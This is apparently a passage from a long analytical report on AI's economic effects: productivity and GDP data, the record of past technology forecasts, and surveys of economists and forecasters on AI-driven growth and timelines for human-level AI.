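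The national gain depends far more on how many kinds of work AI is used for than on how quickly it writes code. If AI cut coding time by 80% and checking still used up half the time saved, the gain would only double, to 0.2%. If every employee in every company saved 5% of their time, the gain would be 5%.

Companies report a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the J-curve, since companies would still be paying to reorganise, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many AI projects don't work.

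Profit is also an imperfect measure of what an economy gains. If all the companies in an industry use AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. A question about whether AI had any effect would also fail to detect a company's gain growing from 1% to 5%. A 2025 MIT report gave a more alarming figure, that 95% of organisations get no return from AI, but it covered only 52 organisations, according to Mint.

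Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, reviewed the evidence in an August 2026 paper from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026). He finds a few convincing cases of AI raising productivity in specific businesses. For the economy as a whole, he concludes that "we do not yet know for sure".

### What data centres add to GDP

Data centres add to GDP as soon as companies build them, but statisticians subtract the imported parts because other countries produced them. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre in the US, including $60 million on imported servers, American GDP rises by $40 million.

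Soto and colleagues estimated this effect for the whole country. They added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annual growth.

| | Late 2025 (Q4) | Early 2026 (Q1) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | +0.75 | +1.18 |
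| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution to growth | +0.14 | +0.73 |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in early 2026, by the estimate available at the time, and AI investment accounted for about a third of that growth. In the previous quarter, GDP growth was only 0.2%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, so AI investment's much smaller contribution of 0.14 percentage points was about 70% of growth. When growth is close to zero, even a small contribution can be a large share of it.

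Estimates of AI's share therefore vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Gizmodo reports that Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

Knightley's estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend on which spending he counts. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50% of growth. Counting only computers and software reduces this to 44%, and subtracting imports reduces it to 36%. He settles on about a third because some of this spending is unrelated to AI. To exclude such spending, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment and attributes everything above it to AI. Soto and colleagues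 warn that such estimates may become less reliable as more time passes after the trend period.

Even a third may overstate what the country would have lost without AI, since some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone to other projects. Knightley finds that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres have also squeezed out home building.

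AI has probably raised consumer spending as well, by making shareholders richer. Household financial wealth has grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and gets a boost of about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. Attributing the whole $33 trillion to AI overstates its effect, and people could cut back if share prices fell.

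A slump in AI investment would reduce GDP by less than the size of the spending suggests, because imports would fall too. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of all kinds subtracted 2.58 percentage points from growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures reported by The Tribune (2026). Output grew 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Over the whole year, though, productivity rose only 2.1%.

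The quarterly figure is a change of about 0.9% in three months, multiplied up to show what would happen if it continued for a year. That also multiplies any error by four. The same thing happened a year earlier, when BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 but 1.9% over the year. ("BLS" is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the figures.)

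Revisions can be large relative to the growth itself. The bureau first estimated productivity growth of 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025 and later cut this to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The 3.6% figure will probably go up, because on 25 November, after the productivity release, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

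That revision also shows how hard software is to measure. Prokerala's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had received new data on its price. They calculate real investment by dividing spending by a price index. If AI makes software cheaper to produce and the index misses part of the price fall, real output will look too low.

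Longer averages are more informative. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years, output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But three of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't explain the whole improvement.

TFP growth, which leaves out the effect of giving workers more equipment, has been much weaker. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this version rose 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose roughly 2.5%. On these figures, nearly all the growth in output per hour came from more equipment per worker, changes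 in the workforce and heavier use of existing capacity, and hardly any from better technology or methods.

We would expect this if companies were buying a lot of AI equipment without yet getting much from it. It doesn't prove that they are getting nothing, because TFP also reflects errors in the other figures, and the J-curve would make it look too low at this stage.

Changes in who works can also raise average productivity. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, republished from The Economist, points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction. If 1% of workers leave and they produced half the average, output per worker rises 0.5% even if the remaining workers produce no more than before.

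### How large an effect the data could detect

In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), economists at the San Francisco Fed, find no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration in productivity growth. They are cautiously optimistic because the data were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge. The San Francisco Fed notes that economists recognised that surge only once it was well under way. However, mixed data are also common when no surge follows.

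A rough calculation shows why a rise in productivity growth takes so long to recognize. Suppose growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, close to its variation in the 2010s. Averaging over *n* years divides this noise by √*n*. A rise stands out clearly once it is about twice the remaining noise, which takes (2 / extra growth)² years, with extra growth in percentage points.

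| Extra labour productivity growth | Where the figure comes from | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points a year | Acemoglu's estimate for AI | About 280 |
| 0.8 points | Aghion and Bunel's estimate if AI matches computers and the internet | About 6 |
| 1.8 points | Anthropic's 2025 estimate | Just over 1 |
| 8 points | Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | Less than 1 |

The calculation assumes that AI's effect starts at full strength, and a gradual effect would take longer to detect. By this standard, the improvement since 2019 of 0.7 points a year is slightly too small to rule out chance. Over almost seven years, it would have to be nearly 0.8 points a year.

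We therefore can't use national data to determine whether Acemoglu is right, or to rule out a moderate boost that began recently. But the data do rule out an economic transformation already in progress, because if AI were adding several points a year to productivity growth, economists would agree that the figures had changed.

Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Comparing industries is a better test, because AI should help most where companies use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) made this comparison in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but AI use explained little of the national improvement since late 2022, which came mostly from a few industries.

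Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how much of their work AI could do, with finance and professional services near the top and construction near the bottom. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but the gaps between the groups had been fairly stable over time. Widening gaps would be early evidence that AI was raising productivity, but as of July 2026 they had not found clear widening.

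## The record of past technology forecasts

Productivity data may take years to show whether AI is transforming the economy, but the dates set by many earlier technology forecasts have already passed. The famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that turned out very right or very wrong. Several researchers have instead scored whole lists of predictions, including the less memorable ones, though their results depend heavily on how strictly they scored.

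### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% got an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite television and lasers, and the worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

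Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, so the other eight fields must have averaged less than 45%. The economist John Kay, writing about the Hudson Institute's work, similarly argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far too much in transport, materials and drugs, and too little only in electronics.

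Amodei's forecast covers both kinds of field. The AI itself belongs to computing, but the cures belong to medicine, where extrapolation did badly.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They gave another 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% and 83%, from which Muehlhauser infers that they put the main hundred above 83%. But they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score for such a list.

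### Which forecasts come true

The largest studies of past technology forecasts began as work for the US Department of Defense. In one of them, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features that might make a forecast more accurate and found that only two made a significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Quantitative methods were also the best at predicting when something would happen, though experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

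This is a reason to trust Amodei and Hassabis more on what AI will eventually do than on the dates, which rest largely on their own judgement. METR has measured a trend in AI time horizons, but nobody has measured a comparable trend in how quickly AI produces cures.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, from 16 reports on subjects such as energy, population and technology. Analysts could check 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions of growth rates. Forecasts based on trends again did better than those based on expert opinion.

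Mullins counted a forecast as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time it covered, which allows long-range forecasts to miss by years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level about five years late, but the forecast covered 28 years, so the 30% rule allows an error of more than eight years. By the same rule, Amodei's remark that four groups of disease will be relics within a decade could come true three years late and still count as a success.

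Mullins also distinguishes inventing something from putting it into general use. By that standard, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Amodei's essay and his later remark differ in much the same way.

Fye and colleagues report that forecast events arrived early about as often as late, as does Mullins. This comparison includes only events that eventually happened, so it leaves out forecasts such as human hibernation, which has never arrived. Forecasters look more optimistic when such failures are included.

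Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for a foundation, Open Philanthropy, and found it hard to learn from. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many used words too vague to check, as in a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. Mullins concluded that all the methods beat uninformed guesses. Muehlhauser is not convinced, because it is unclear how often an uninformed guess about, say, satellites would come true.

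### Lenient and strict scoring

Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book helped popularise the singularity, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. He counted 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. The futurist Andy Hines reports that Kurzweil rated just 3% as wrong. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence for the 86% figure, and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate (7%) had come true.

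Ratings by volunteers on the LessWrong forum fell between these two. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that they rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that these totals add up individual votes, even though the raters chose which predictions to rate. About 12% of the votes for 2019 were "true", but only 3 of 105 predictions had an average rating that rounds to "true".

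One of Kurzweil's failed predictions closely resembles today's forecasts. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He said medicine was adding almost half a year annually at the time, but Luu puts the American figure at 0.2 years. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had not become famous for being right, so he asked Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column shows the results when every ambiguous case or near miss is counted as wrong.

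| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

For Asimov's predictions about technology alone, the choice changes the hit rate from 73% to 48%. The samples are also small. Among his difficult technology predictions that had a date, Asimov got five right and one wrong. By standard statistics, his true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

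Karnofsky concludes that the writers did "fine". Many of their correct predictions were far from obvious, such as Asimov's 1964 forecast that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He adds that the writers were guessing casually, whereas people who now forecast transformative AI spend thousands of hours on evidence and state probabilities. He argues that even a hit rate like Asimov's would be enough reason to take those forecasts seriously.

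Luu thinks Karnofsky reads the results too generously. Arb counted some predictions as right that said only that something "may well" happen, and most of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in the missing dates with the writer's average. Luu also doubts that stating a probability improves a forecast if the number is a guess. Lenient grading raises the scores in his own review too. He gives the programmer Steve Yegge 50% on a strict reading of nine predictions from 2004, but 78% to 89% if being roughly right is enough.

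Luu's sample has faults too. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list but chose the successful forecasters from memory. A forecaster's accuracy also means little if the predictions were easy. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against unlikely claims.

Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and near misses deserve some credit on that question. But Amodei's compressed century is a forecast about speed, so it fails if its medical advances arrive on the ordinary schedule, even if it described them accurately. Luu's strict scoring is therefore the better test of such forecasts, and few futurists do well on it.

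### Nuclear power, cancer, the genome and self-driving cars

Hit rates don't explain why forecasts fail. The cause was different in each of four famous cases.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". A 1967 forecast that Muehlhauser quotes expected installed power in the European Economic Community to grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that the forecast must have been for nuclear power alone. By 2000 the community's six original members had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, 24 times the 1970 figure but only a quarter of the forecast.

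The reactors worked, but they cost too much. Each one was a huge construction project assembled on site, and safety rules became stricter, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Long delays added interest costs. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion, but they cost more than $30 billion and were finished about seven years late. Costs also rose in France, which built most of its reactors in about 15 years with strong government support, so regulation was not the whole problem.

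The war on cancer failed at an earlier stage, because researchers had money and political support but didn't yet understand the disease. In 1969 campaigners bought newspaper advertisements urging President Nixon to cure cancer by 1976, and in 1971 he signed a law that greatly increased research funding. Biologists didn't show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a virus came from a normal gene in healthy cells. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The campaign had some success, since doctors learned to cure most childhood leukaemia.

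In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Sequencing then improved more than almost anyone expected, with the cost per genome falling from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 now. But common diseases turned out to involve hundreds or thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so identifying the variants rarely showed how to treat the disease. The clearest successes have been in rare diseases and some cancers. The first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, was approved in 2023 at a price of about $2 million per patient.

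Genome sequencing is the most relevant case for Amodei's forecast, because he gives it as an example of a major discovery. Sequencing became 100,000 times cheaper, but medicine did not speed up anywhere near tenfold. He could reply that scientists had more data than they could interpret, and that AI will fix this. But even with better interpretation, new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials.

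Self-driving cars were late mainly because the technology was not ready. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless taxi fleet by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Handling rare events proved much harder than ordinary driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes how authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets after the vehicles caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and injured people. That order stopped one company, Cruise, but its rival Waymo continued and now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

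In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that 50 major American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He has already settled that prediction, and relaxed its terms to count services in which remote staff can step in. The looser terms favored the optimists, though he was still judging his own forecast. Even after the cars worked, companies had to expand city by city, with new vehicles, depots and permits in each. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) thinks the success or failure of driverless taxis in the United States now depends on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and that the number to watch is how often humans have to intervene.

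### Solar power and AI benchmarks

Official forecasters have made equally large errors in the other direction. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts of solar power worldwide by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, 14 years early, whereas Mullins's rule would allow an error of about six years.

The IEA describes such figures as scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts, and governments did later increase their support for solar. But the agency's projections stayed too low for years because it assumed annual installations would level off. Panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s, which attracted more buyers and gave manufacturers more experience. Extrapolating the price trend would have been more accurate than relying on the agency's experts, which is consistent with Fye and colleagues' results.

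Solar panels and nuclear reactors both generate electricity, but factories make millions of identical panels, while companies build reactors one at a time. AI software is even easier to copy than panels. Clinical trials are more like reactors, because each one needs its own sites, staff, patients and approvals.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute reports that, across this question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%,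 and experts about 25%.

Forecasters don't seem to have fully corrected this error. In the summer of 2026, they still thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far off. But all these forecasts are about what AI can do on tests or in mathematics, so they don't show that the same people will underestimate how quickly AI changes hospitals or GDP.

### AI predictions that have come due

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. More than four decades after that 1985 deadline, AI still can't do most physical jobs. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Both forecasts failed because the machines weren't good enough, not because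 people were slow to adopt them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in November 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both deadlines have passed. Regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, and some match specialists at finding particular problems. But hospitals still train radiologists, and in 2025 many American hospitals could not hire enough of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

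Altman predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs show that this came true on time. But the prediction was less daring than it sounds, because even a modest new result would have fulfilled it. DeepMind had already announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found new mathematical results, including a faster way to multiply some matrices.

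Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", and it has not clearly arrived. AI now matches or beats the best humans on some mathematical problems, but OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. His forecast could still be right, because "as early as" gives only the earliest plausible date. His January 2025 guess of 2026 or 2027 is easier to check and has another year to run.

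*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and numbers. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%. When its creators graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, they estimated that the quantitative measures had progressed about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

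In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers, at far greater speed, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. A one-year delay is small compared with Simon's errors, but the grades cover only the first, least dramatic part of the scenario. The people who wrote the scenario also did the grading, and they did it before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The growth of time horizons and benchmark scores is the easiest part to extrapolate. Nobody can yet grade the scenario's predictions about AI taking over AI research or about the effects on society.

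### Which claims arrive early, on time or late

| Kind of claim | Cases | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| A measured trend in computing or a mass-produced product continues | Computing in Albright's study, solar power, AI benchmarks since 2022 | Early or on time |
| A machine reaches a human level that nobody has measured progress towards | Simon's predictions, driverless cars | Years to decades late |
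| A technology transforms a whole profession or industry | Nuclear power, radiology | Late, and smaller than promised |
| A scientific advance leads to cures for most diseases | The war on cancer, the genome, Kurzweil on lifespan | Decades late, or not yet |

The claims lower in the table depend on more steps succeeding one after another. Cheaper genome sequencing saves no lives until it leads to a treatment that reaches patients, and a delay at any step delays that treatment. In computing, by contrast, a forecaster can be right by predicting only that chips will get cheaper.

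The pattern comes from a handful of cases, most of them famous because they went badly wrong or surprisingly well. The larger studies have better samples, but the analysts could check only about half of the usable forecasts, and those may have been the easiest to check. Many of the successes in computing share one cause, the steady fall in the cost of chips, so they are not really separate evidence. Simon's forecasts failed even though he also worked in computing.

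None of the earlier technologies could do research by itself. If AI can find drug targets, design trials and invent better laboratory tools, it might shorten the steps that slowed the genome's use in medicine. This is the best reason to think the old pattern may not hold, but forecasters also thought the genome would remove the main obstacle to new cures.

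## What economists, forecasters and financial markets expect

Most economists expect fairly ordinary growth even if AI learns to do research by itself. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast that if AI could cut years of research to months or days by 2030, the US economy would grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% now. Long-term interest rates give little sign that investors expect much faster growth. Meanwhile, the heads of AI laboratories have been moving up the dates by which they expect AI to match people.

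### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described three levels AI might reach by the end of 2030. The percentages are the economists' average odds.

- **Slow (39%).** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
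- **Moderate (47%).** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid (14%).** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, writes prize-winning books, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The rapid scenario is close to Amodei's powerful AI but also includes capable robots.

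Superforecasters were the most doubtful about rapid progress, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had recently underestimated AI more than experts had.

### Growth with and without rapid progress

Respondents forecast average yearly growth in real GDP for two five-year periods, first using their own odds for AI progress and then assuming the rapid scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast. The last column gives a range, and the typical respondent saw a 10% chance of growth below it and a 10% chance of growth above it.

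| Group | Average odds of rapid scenario | Own forecast, 2025–29 | Own forecast, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 | Range if rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

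The economists' 2.5% forecast is optimistic compared with most others. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with were between 1.9% and 2.1% for the late 2020s. The economists also expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5% by 2050, a gain in the middle of the range of economists' estimates based on the tasks AI can do. In the rapid scenario, the economy would reach $54.7 trillion by 2050, a quarter larger than in the economists' own forecast.

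But no group's median forecast comes near 30% a year, a growth rate that Erdil and Besiroglu consider about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all work. The AI experts gave the highest forecasts, and a quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues report that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all other factors. Some of these respondents doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, because it is unclear whether an economy in outer space would count toward US GDP.

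The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that businesses would adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and personal computers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power stations and chip factories. Some thought very capable AI could reduce GDP by causing unrest or a catastrophe, or by leading many people to stop working.

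The choice of periods could hide a boom. One economist wrote that AI would raise growth most while industries were adopting it, so growth could be much lower in the five years after 2045 if they had finished by then. Someone who expected the economy to double in the late 2030s and then return to normal growth could therefore have given the same two answers as someone who expected no boom.

### What the experts disagree about

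Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

They combine the economists' forecasts into a single distribution. In effect, they pick a scenario at random according to the odds, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist considers possible. Outcomes differ partly because each economist is unsure and partly because economists disagree. They may be unsure or disagree about which scenario will happen, or about how the economy will change within it.

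| Source of variation in economists' GDP forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about the economy matters roughly 50 times as much as their disagreement about AI. Most of the variation in their growth forecasts, however, comes from each economist being very unsure about future growth, rather than from disagreement between them.

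The comparison is less decisive than it looks because, by these figures, the average economist expected rapid progress to raise growth in 2025–29 by only about one percentage point. With so small an effect, disagreement about the scenario would have accounted for less than a tenth of the variation even if half the economists had been certain of the rapid scenario and the other half certain that it would not happen. The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so any disagreement over which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy.

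More seriously, the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may have very different expectations of AI's abilities in 2045, and the calculation counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. Still, the result shows that many economists who expect modest growth don't assume AI will stay weak for the next few years.

### A superforecaster's objections

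One of the superforecasters, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, was shocked by the results. In *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger reports answering a near-identical survey in February 2026 and giving the rapid scenario a 49% chance and the slow one 3%. The blogger also forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output about 260-fold.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s, whether progress until 2030 is moderate or rapid. The blogger mainly argues that adoption depends on capability, because sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies, which would not need to reorganise. This is a serious objection to the economists' comparison with electricity, but it is weaker for hospitals, power grids and other businesses that need permits, buildings and public trust before they can open.

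The post also suggests that AI company employees who had seen the least effect from AI were the most willing to spend hours on a survey. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited, or about 3%, finished. But the bias could be in the opposite direction, since people who think AI will change everything may be keener to answer questions about it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and continent made little difference to the growth forecasts.

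### How much would newer evidence change the answers?

The survey closed months before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Respondents might now think the rapid scenario much more likely, but this would raise their growth forecasts only modestly. The median economist expected growth in the late 2040s of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighted by the probabilities economists gave each scenario, the average is about 2.6%. It would rise to 3.1% if the rapid scenario had a 50% probability and the slow one 10%.

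The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, put similar questions to a separate panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 in that scenario was 3.0%, slightly lower than in the main survey. The panel's computer scientists expected 5.0%.

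The events of autumn 2026 also don't fit any of the scenarios neatly. AI has produced proofs beyond what the rapid scenario required of an AI paralegal or programmer, while robots are still far from working in any home. Each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. If AI develops that way, a forecast for AI that can think but not handle objects would be more useful, but nobody in the survey gave one.

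Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth because the survey website displayed historical figures prominently. Superforecasters cited past growth more often than any other reason. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the figures from half the respondents and comparing the answers.

### Dates for human-level AI

In other surveys, estimates of when AI will match people differ by decades, largely because the definitions of that event differ. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the group asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

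The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a similar question in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date of that agreement at 2050 if it happens. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus, which is open to anyone, expect AGI much earlier.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates to about four years later in a December 2025 model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) attributes the change to the new model's more detailed treatment of limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The model predates the faster progress of 2026.

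| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a text conversation test, a maths exam and a video game test | August 2028 |
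| Metaculus, July 2026, "general" AI | One system that passes a harder conversation test, exams and coding problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | AI that develops software almost on its own | May 2031 |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | AI far more intelligent than people | July 2034 |

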